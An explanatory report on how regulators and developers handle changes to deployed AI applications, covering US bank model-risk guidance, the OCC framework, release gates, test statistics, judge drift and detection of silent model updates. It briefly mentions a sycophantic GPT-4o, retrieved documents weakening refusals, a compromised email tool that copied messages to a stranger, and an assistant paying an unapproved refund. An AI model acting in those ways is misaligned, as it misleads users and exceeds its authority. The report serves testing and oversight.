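Banks have had rules about changing models for longer than most industries, because they use statistical models to decide who gets a loan. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance they had relied on since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It advises them to validate a model before first using it, and to decide how often to revalidate it based partly on how often and how much it changes.

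The guidance covers vendor models. Even if a bank never sees the vendor's code or data, sound practice includes validating the product, monitoring it and evaluating any adjustments made for the bank. The guidance also advises banks to assess risk in aggregate, including "interactions and dependencies among models".

All of this would be useful for language models, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank buys a formula that scores loan applicants and connects it to a chatbot that explains the result, the guidance covers only the formula. The definition of a model also leaves out deterministic, rule-based software, such as a fixed limit on what the chatbot may refund. For everything outside the guidance, the agencies tell banks to apply their own risk management. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers.

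The agencies announced in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the guidance, that they would ask for information on banks' use of generative AI. By June, examiners were already asking banks about vendors, kill switches and whether AI tools could reach data beyond their authorised limits, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

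On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that is mainly about generative and agentic systems. The title comes from the US government's new name for artificial intelligence. The framework creates no new requirements, is worded mostly in terms of "may" and "could", and isn't something the OCC expects banks to assess themselves against. Still, it shows what an examiner might ask, and it comes closer than the April guidance to treating an application as a set of layers.

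The framework suggests that a bank document a system's purpose before deployment and again after a material change. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) lists what the document may contain, including who may use the system, which data and systems it may access, and when a person must review its actions. The OCC adds that a bank may write these limits in terms it can test. The document lets a bank recognise some changes without measuring their effects, such as an assistant gaining access to a database that isn't on the list.

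*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains that under the framework, validating a system once may not be enough if prompts, model updates or vendors can change its behaviour. Steptoe concludes that giving an agent more authority can change its risk even when the model stays the same. AISI's tests with internet access support that conclusion.

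The framework applies only to banks the OCC supervises. Other banks still have the April guidance, including its footnote, and whatever their own examiners ask of them.

### The same four edits under each set of rules

Suppose a bank's assistant helps staff decide on loan applications, which makes it high-risk in the EU, and the dosing software is a medical device in the US. Both teams make the same four edits. The table shows whether each edit would trigger a new assessment, treating the EU's high-risk duties as if they already applied.

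| Edit | EU high-risk rules | EU compute test | FDA | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded system prompt | Unclear, depends on the effect | No | Not if an authorised plan covers it, otherwise depends on the effect | Left to the bank |
| New document collection | Unclear, depends on the effect | No | Same as for the prompt | Left to the bank, but new data is a reason to look again |
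| Tool with write access | Probably | No | Probably | No duty, but the strongest case for review |
| Provider's silent model update | Yes if it affects compliance, but the bank may not know | No | Depends on the effect, and hard to plan for | No duty, but the bank remains accountable |

Adding a write tool is the easiest case. If the loan assistant could only recommend a decision and can now record one, its purpose has arguably changed, and so has the role of the person who was supposed to check it. The same is true if the dosing software begins to enter orders itself. The OCC ranks systems by the consequences of failure because a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026).

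A new document collection is harder to judge because documents can change an application in ways that have little to do with their quality. A bank that loads its updated lending policy into its loan assistant would expect some decisions to change and would probably check them. It might not do the same after adding news articles for background, though experiments have found that documents on a related subject can weaken a model's refusals. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists changes of data, model, provider and purpose, but not of prompt, as occasions for revisiting privacy under the OCC's framework.

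Under both the EU and FDA rules, whether a reworded prompt counts as a change depends on its effect, which someone has to measure or guess. A team will usually guess that a line about tone is harmless, but xAI's instruction to match the tone of a thread was not.

The silent update is the most awkward of the four because the EU's definition covers "a change to an AI system" without requiring that the system's provider made it. A model supplier could in principle cause a substantial modification of somebody else's product, and the bank would then owe a new assessment for a change it hadn't made and might not have noticed. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the companies that supply its components, covering the information and technical access it needs. A careful bank would use that agreement to demand notice of updates. But the article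 exempts suppliers who make tools available under a free and open-source licence, which could cover a package such as postmark-mcp.

A US bank may buy software from a vendor that built it on another company's model, and have no contract with that company. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that the bank remains accountable if the embedded model fails. It advises banks to check their contracts for change notices and audit rights, neither of which the OCC requires.

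### Narrow and broad triggers

The best argument for narrow triggers, which require a new assessment for fewer kinds of change, is that they let developers fix problems quickly. When OpenAI saw in April 2025 that GPT-4o was behaving badly, it changed the system prompt the same night. If that edit had required a four-week assessment, users would have had the worse version for four more weeks. Delaying a security fix that long could do more damage than a badly worded prompt.

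Assessing every edit also takes time and money. A team that makes three edits a week and needs four weeks to assess each one would have twelve under assessment at any time. By the time an assessment ended, later edits would have replaced the configuration it covered. Saving the edits for a few large releases would avoid this, but it would make it harder to find which edit had caused a problem, a difficulty Anthropic had with Claude Code.

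American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the 2011 banking guidance was about the danger of bad models, while its replacement also covers the danger of not using models. It also suggests that regulators left out generative AI because the technology changes too fast for any fixed framework. That is a fair reason not to write detailed rules, but a weaker one for leaving banks without even the general advice on vendors and aggregate risk, which would apply to a language model almost word for word.

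The argument for broad triggers is that people are bad at predicting the effects of small edits. A different system prompt ruined GPT-4o-mini's phishing detection in Litvak's tests, and access to Wikipedia weakened a small model's refusals in Yu and colleagues' tests. A rule based on compute would cover neither change. A rule that lets the team decide what counts as a material change probably wouldn't cover the addition of Wikipedia, because search seems to make answers more reliable.

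Broad triggers seem better supported, as long as the review they trigger takes little work. Every edit, including a prompt edit, could require a short fixed set of tests, like those some developers already run before a release. A full assessment would follow if the tests found a problem or if the application gained new data, permissions or a new purpose. For urgent fixes, a regulator could borrow the FDA's idea of approving certain steps in advance, such as switching off a tool or restoring an earlier version, and require the tests within days. Even these steps carry some risk. For example, the earlier version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic.

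Neither kind of trigger helps when the responsible company doesn't know about a change. A rule for silent updates would have to require the supplier to announce each new version before customers receive it, or to keep the old version available while they test the new one.

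## Testing and releasing changes in every layer

The kitchen-appliance shop has no legal duty to retest its assistant after an edit, so it must decide what to test and when to release. Suppose its developer wants to add the manufacturers' repair manuals to the documents that the assistant searches. This could make the assistant's answers less safe, even though the manuals are accurate and the model, prompt and tools stay the same. In An and colleagues' tests, Wikipedia passages raised Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers from 0.3% to 9.2%.

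### Recording what is running

The developer first needs a record of the current configuration to compare the new one with and return to. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose such a record for AI agents in banks. It lists the model and its version, the tools, the other systems the agent depends on, and a hash of the system prompt (a short code that changes if even one character of the prompt changes). The harness recomputes the hash at every request and suspends the agent if the result differs from the registered hash. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their framework only in a simulation, which didn't include this check.

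The shop should compute the hash from all the standing text that reaches the model, because a hash of the prompt file alone could miss a code update like the one that brought back Grok's retired instructions. The shop should also record the guardrail versions and thresholds, the runtime settings, the tools' versions and descriptions, and a dated copy of the document collection. It can record only a name for some parts, because it can't inspect the model's weights or the payment company's code.

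Amazon Web Services' *Evolve agent prompts, tool calls, and configurations to reflect evolving business needs* similarly recommends that each prompt have an owner, a version history and a record of its test results. Teams move a prompt from draft to review to active use, then archive it when they retire it. The application looks up the active prompt by an identifier, so the team can restore an earlier version within minutes without changing the code.

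### Sorting changes by what they can reach

AWS's *Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* sorts changes by technical scope (such as prompt, tool or model) and by business impact. A wording tweak with no business impact goes through quickly, while a new tool that affects legal compliance gets a full review. This matches the amount of review to the expected impact, but someone has to judge that impact before any test has measured it, so a change like Anthropic's 25-word limit could have passed as a wording tweak.

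A developer can avoid most of this guesswork by asking what a change is able to reach, whatever its purpose.

| What the change reaches | Example at the shop | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the model reads or does | New colour for the chat window | None for AI risk |
| Text in the model's input | Prompt line, repair manuals, tool description | A fixed set covering every category of harm, plus tests aimed at the change |
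| The model, guardrails or runtime settings | Successor model, lower reasoning effort | The same, with more runs |
| New data or permissions | Access to email, higher refund limit | The same, plus tests in combination with existing data and tools |

Every prompt edit then gets at least the fixed set. So do the repair manuals, along with some questions about dangerous repairs.

### Contracts and release gates

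*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes how a company could decide whether to accept a new model version. The company first writes a "production contract", a list of measurable rules for the application's behaviour. It then groups its tests by risk and runs each test several times. A "compatibility gate" compares each group's results with that group's threshold and holds the update for review if any group falls short. For a coding assistant, the paper suggests requiring that more than 95% of database code pass its tests, all structured output be valid, and no code break the security rules.

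The same method works for changes in the other layers. The shop's contract might look like this:

| Risk category | Condition for release (invented) |
|---|---|
| Refund requests to the payment tool | All 1,000 in a valid format |
| Wrong statement of refund rights | At most 3% |
| Dangerous repair advice | At most 1%, and no clear rise |
| Another customer's data disclosed | None in 3,000 tests |

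Separate thresholds prevent a gain in one category from hiding a loss in another. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for judging whole deployed systems, gives a further reason for them. It subtracts the expected cost of some failures, such as a refund paid in error, from the value of the system's work. For severe harms, such as disclosure of sensitive personal data, it sets a maximum probability that applies whatever the gains elsewhere. If the shop relied only on its weighted total, a large enough fall in rude replies could offset an extra leak. Under *RADE*, each limit should also hold for every affected group of users, since an average can meet the limit while one group fares much worse.

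The evidence that contracts and gates work is thin. Chishti and colleagues tried the method by hand on seven Claude models with 25 coding prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Code for logins and databases varied little between models, but structured output varied more. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript when asked for Python. Such errors could break a program that expects an exact format.

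Chishti and colleagues also report that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggest that Anthropic had changed its infrastructure without announcing it. Chance could explain this equally well. A model that fails a test one time in five will pass five runs in a row 33% of the time. The trial shows that a small team can follow the procedure and find formatting problems with it, but not how many harmful releases a gate would stop. Chishti and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by intuition.

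### How many tests a gate needs

No finite number of tests can show that an application meets a rule such as "no security violations", which requires a true failure rate of zero. If an application fails each independent test with probability p, it passes 300 in a row with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. Zero failures in 300 tests therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without a failure. The tests must be independent, and a developer learns much less from 300 rewordings of one question than from 300 different questions.

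Finding out whether a change has made things worse takes more tests still. Let p₁ be the failure rate of the running version and p₂ that of the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (a two-sided test), each version needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

tests.

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Tests per version |
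|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.6% | about 7,800 |
| 0.3% | 1.0% | about 2,100 |
| 0.3% | 9.2% | under 100 |

The last row uses Llama-3-8B's rates without and with Wikipedia. If the repair manuals had an effect that large, the shop could detect it in an afternoon. But a test with 300 questions per version would miss a doubling from 0.3% to 0.6% more than 90% of the time. A gate that blocks only statistically significant rises would usually let the doubling through, so the developer should also look at the largest rise consistent with the results.

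Testing more categories makes a false alarm more likely. If the shop tests 20 unchanged categories, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of at least one. It can use new questions to retest any category that raises an alarm before it blocks the release.

### Comparing the same prompts before and after

A new version can have the same failure rate as the current one but fail on different prompts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts fail in the current version and 10 different ones fail in the new version. The failure rate is 1% in both, but the outcome has changed for 20 prompts, or 2%. Customers who send the 10 newly failing prompts used to get a safe answer and no longer do.

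Abbas and colleagues propose a drift measure that counts such flips:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request, and g is the type of outcome a version produces, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. In the example above, the outcomes are passing and failing. A high D gives the developer a list of requests to inspect, but it doesn't mean that the new version is worse.

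Some prompts will flip between passing and failing by chance. If each of the 1,000 prompts had a 1% chance of failing on each run, two runs of the same version would differ on about 2% of them (2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198), which is as much drift as in the example. The developer therefore has to run the old version twice to measure how much its results vary, and repeat the prompts that flipped between versions. If a prompt fails in none of 50 runs on the old version and in 30 of 50 on the new one, the change is real.

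The measure also misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. If the assistant used to give the correct deadline for returns and now gives a wrong one, both count as answers. Abbas and colleagues therefore pair the drift measure with a check for correctness. They also recommend testing every update with two sets of prompts, a permanent one to show whether old behaviour has broken and a fresh one to cover newer kinds of request. With only the permanent set, the shop might never test the assistant on the new manuals.

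### When the test itself changes

If the developer uses a language model to grade the application's answers, changing that model's version or prompt can change the scores even if the application stays the same.

*Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, Yuchen Zhu's study for a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, shows how much a judge's grades can change when its instructions are reworded. Zhu saved a set of model outputs and had the judge grade them again with the new wording. In one comparison, ChatGPT graded eight Gemini outputs on overall quality and on whether they followed a required three-part structure.

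| Version of the judge's prompt | Outputs with a broken structure | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 8 | 0.0 |
| First revision | 0 of 8 | 8.0 |
| Second revision | 0 of 8 | 10.0 |

The eight outputs were identical each time, but a team reading only the scores would have first rejected the system and then given it full marks. This example shows that a judge's prompt can decide the result, but it covers too small a part of the data to show how often that happens.

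Zhu also varied the prompts that produced the outputs. When the prompts implied the required format instead of stating it, broken structures rose from 8 to 34 of 48 gradings, and the average score fell from 7.69 to 2.75. These figures all come from the original judge prompt, so they are comparable. Zhu recommends keeping the judge's version fixed and never pooling scores from different judge versions. If the shop must change its judge, it should use the new one to grade saved answers from both versions of the assistant.

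A judge can also change without the developer's knowledge, because it often runs on another company's servers. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendation, records which judge produced each set of scores and compares every run with earlier ones. The comparison shows that the scores have shifted, but not whether the judge or the product caused the shift.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two causes with anchors, a fixed set of old answers that people have graded. The current judge regrades some of them at regular intervals. Changes to the shop's assistant can't affect these saved answers, so if the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades shifts, the judge must have changed.

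Li also found that a common way of monitoring a judge raises too many false alarms. Many teams run a test with a 5% error rate each time a new grade arrives, and every repetition is another chance of a false alarm. On Li's data, this raised an alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative tracks a number that starts at 1 and grows when the grades on the anchors keep moving in one direction. If the judge is unchanged, the number can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A team can therefore check it as often as it likes without raising that limit.

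When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 3.5 Flash, the method detected the changed judge in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product. After a switch to stricter grading instructions, it identified the right cause in 110 of 120 runs. But if the product and the judge both seem to have changed at about the same time, the rule attributes the change to the judge, because the judge's grades can no longer be trusted. The shop would then need to regrade recent answers with a judge it trusts, or it could dismiss a real decline as a grading error.

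### Releasing, watching and going back

Once the manuals pass the gate, the shop can give the new configuration to a few customers first. This limits the damage from anything the tests missed, but it is a poor way to detect small changes. If the assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day and 5% of them use the new version, collecting the 7,800 conversations needed to detect a rise from 0.3% to 0.6% would take 78 days. A trial of a few days will reveal a broken refund tool, but probably not a slightly higher rate of leaks.

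Guardrail changes are safer to test because developers can run a new guardrail on live traffic without acting on its verdicts. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco does this. Its engineers release each change as a separate version that can't be edited, and leave the version customers are using as it is. The new version first runs in "shadow mode", where it judges requests but blocks nothing. Engineers compare how often each version flags requests, review the differences, and then move customers over gradually. If something goes wrong, customers can return to the old version, which is still running.

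The shop should also run its current guardrail on inputs that include the new manuals, since retrieved documents changed guardrails' verdicts in tests by She and colleagues, even though the guardrails had not been edited. Shadow mode is harder for an assistant with tools. A shadow copy must not pay refunds, so it needs a simulated payment tool, which may not behave exactly like the real one.

After release, the shop should monitor each category and topic separately. In one of Li's experiments, answers became slightly worse on a single topic. A monitor that tracked each topic detected the decline, but one that pooled all topics never did, even when it sent 30% of the answers to its more accurate judge. If the shop pools all its results, it could miss worse advice about microwave ovens among thousands of good answers about deliveries.

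An application can also start giving wrong answers when nothing in it has changed. If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the assistant, every customer who asks will get the wrong deadline. AWS suggests reviewing an agent periodically, for example each quarter, to check that it still fits the business's rules.

When the shop has to roll back a release, it should restore the whole recorded configuration. Suppose it released the manuals together with a prompt line that tells the assistant never to give instructions for opening a microwave oven. Restoring only the old prompt would remove that safeguard but leave the manuals in place, a combination that nobody had tested. A rollback also won't recover a refund, recall an email or delete a note that the assistant saved in its memory.

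### Silent updates and pinned versions

All of this depends on the shop knowing when something has changed. Model providers often let customers pin a version, as developers can pin a version of a tool, but customers can't easily check whether the model behind the version name has changed.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked LLM APIs for changes from outside the companies that run them. Every hour, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve particular models, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, none of them among OpenAI's 19. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models. Many companies host these models, and users might expect them to stay fixed. Two providers replied that they couldn't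 share details, and two others didn't reply.

A later method works without those probabilities, which many providers don't reveal. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to start the reply. Even a tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, so a model that used to alternate between the two tokens settles on one. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. Hourly checks would cost about 50 cents per endpoint per year.

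Neither method shows whether a change is harmful. New hardware or serving software can shift the first token without making any answer less safe. Providers have also not confirmed most of the suspected changes. The checks are best used to trigger the shop's fixed set of tests.

Some evidence on silent updates is weaker than it sounds. In one well-known result, the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% in three months of 2023. The study behind that figure compared explicitly different versions, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out, but Chishti and colleagues cite the fall as having happened "without any version change".

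Even if the provider keeps a pinned model's weights fixed, a fault in the software that serves them can make its answers worse. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks, affecting up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst point. Pinning also stops working when the provider retires that version.

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose suspending an agent as soon as its provider changes the model version, and reinstating it only after it passes its tests again. They allow no exceptions in the two riskier of their three tiers. That may suit a bank's trading agent, but the shop would lose its assistant without warning. The shop could instead switch off refunds and let the assistant keep answering questions until the tests finish, or keep a backup model that has already passed them.

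### Whether anyone can afford this

Retesting single answers after each edit costs less in computing than it might seem. At the prices in Li's study, a call to a strong judge cost about $0.0016, so grading 7,800 answers from each of two versions would cost about $24, plus the cost of generating the answers. Testing agents that take many steps can cost far more. If one run cost 50 cents (an invented figure), the 1.3 million runs needed to check every combination of ten notes, ten prompts and ten tools would cost $650,000. Teams also need people to write the tests and inspect the flips, and those people have limited time.

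Developers therefore need ways to test less. One way is tiered testing, as in the table of changes above, where changes with a wider reach get more testing. Narayanan and Nagaraj apply tiers to whole agents, asking for at least 500 sample runs for the riskiest and 50 for the least risky. Fifty runs can still miss failures, since an application that fails on 2% of requests has a 36% chance of passing all 50.

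In pairwise testing, the developer tests fewer configurations by picking a small set in which every pair of settings appears at least once. Ten changes that can each be on or off make 1,024 configurations, but six well-chosen ones cover every pair. Three changes need only four configurations. The table applies this to the three changes that together let the shop's assistant pay an unapproved £300 refund.

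| Configuration tested | Old approval in memory | "Do not ask" line in prompt | Higher refund limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | safe |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | safe |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | safe |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | safe |

The four rows cover every pair of settings, and all four are safe. The failure occurs only when all three changes are combined, which is the configuration the shop plans to release. The shop should always add that configuration to the set. Even then, the tests can catch the failure only if they include a request from the customer whose old approval is in the memory.

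Runtime checks examine actions as the assistant takes them, so the developer doesn't have to predict the combinations. Zhang and colleagues' monitor is one example, and a fixed refund limit in the payment tool is a simpler one.

| Approach | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|
| Tiered testing | Changes that someone puts in too low a tier, and rare failures in the tiers with few tests |
| Pairwise testing | Failures that need three or more changes, and changes that outsiders make without notice |
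| Runtime checks | Harmful answers that involve no action, actions the check doesn't recognise, and anything a tool's server does after the call |

The approaches miss different failures, so it makes sense to combine them. The shop could run its fixed set on every change to the model's input and use pairwise tests only for new data or permissions. It could also put hard limits on refunds and email recipients, where a missed failure does the most harm. No approach in the table would reliably catch the hidden copies that postmark-mcp sent, so the shop would also have to review its tools' code.

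### When a fix can't wait

AWS warns that when a process is too cumbersome for urgent changes, teams bypass it and follow an informal process that nobody records. A better approach is to define a shorter process in advance and limit which changes may use it.

When Cisco's analysts learn of a new attack, they can update the company's guardrails without retraining a model by writing a signature, a rule that blocks text matching a known pattern. They test it on stored prompts to see what it newly blocks, then release it gradually. A new detection model takes days to weeks because its effects are harder to predict, so Swanda and colleagues use signatures as temporary protection until the model is ready.

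The shop's short path could cover switching off a tool, tightening a limit and restoring a recorded configuration. If it had learned that its email connector was copying messages to a stranger, it should have switched the connector off at once and tested afterwards. But without an email tool, the assistant might still promise customers a confirmation that never arrives, so the developer should run the fixed set of tests the same day. A new prompt line written in a hurry is less suitable for the short path because it can affect everything the model does. If the shop has to add one, it should first run the few hundred tests that would reveal a large effect, then run the rest after release.
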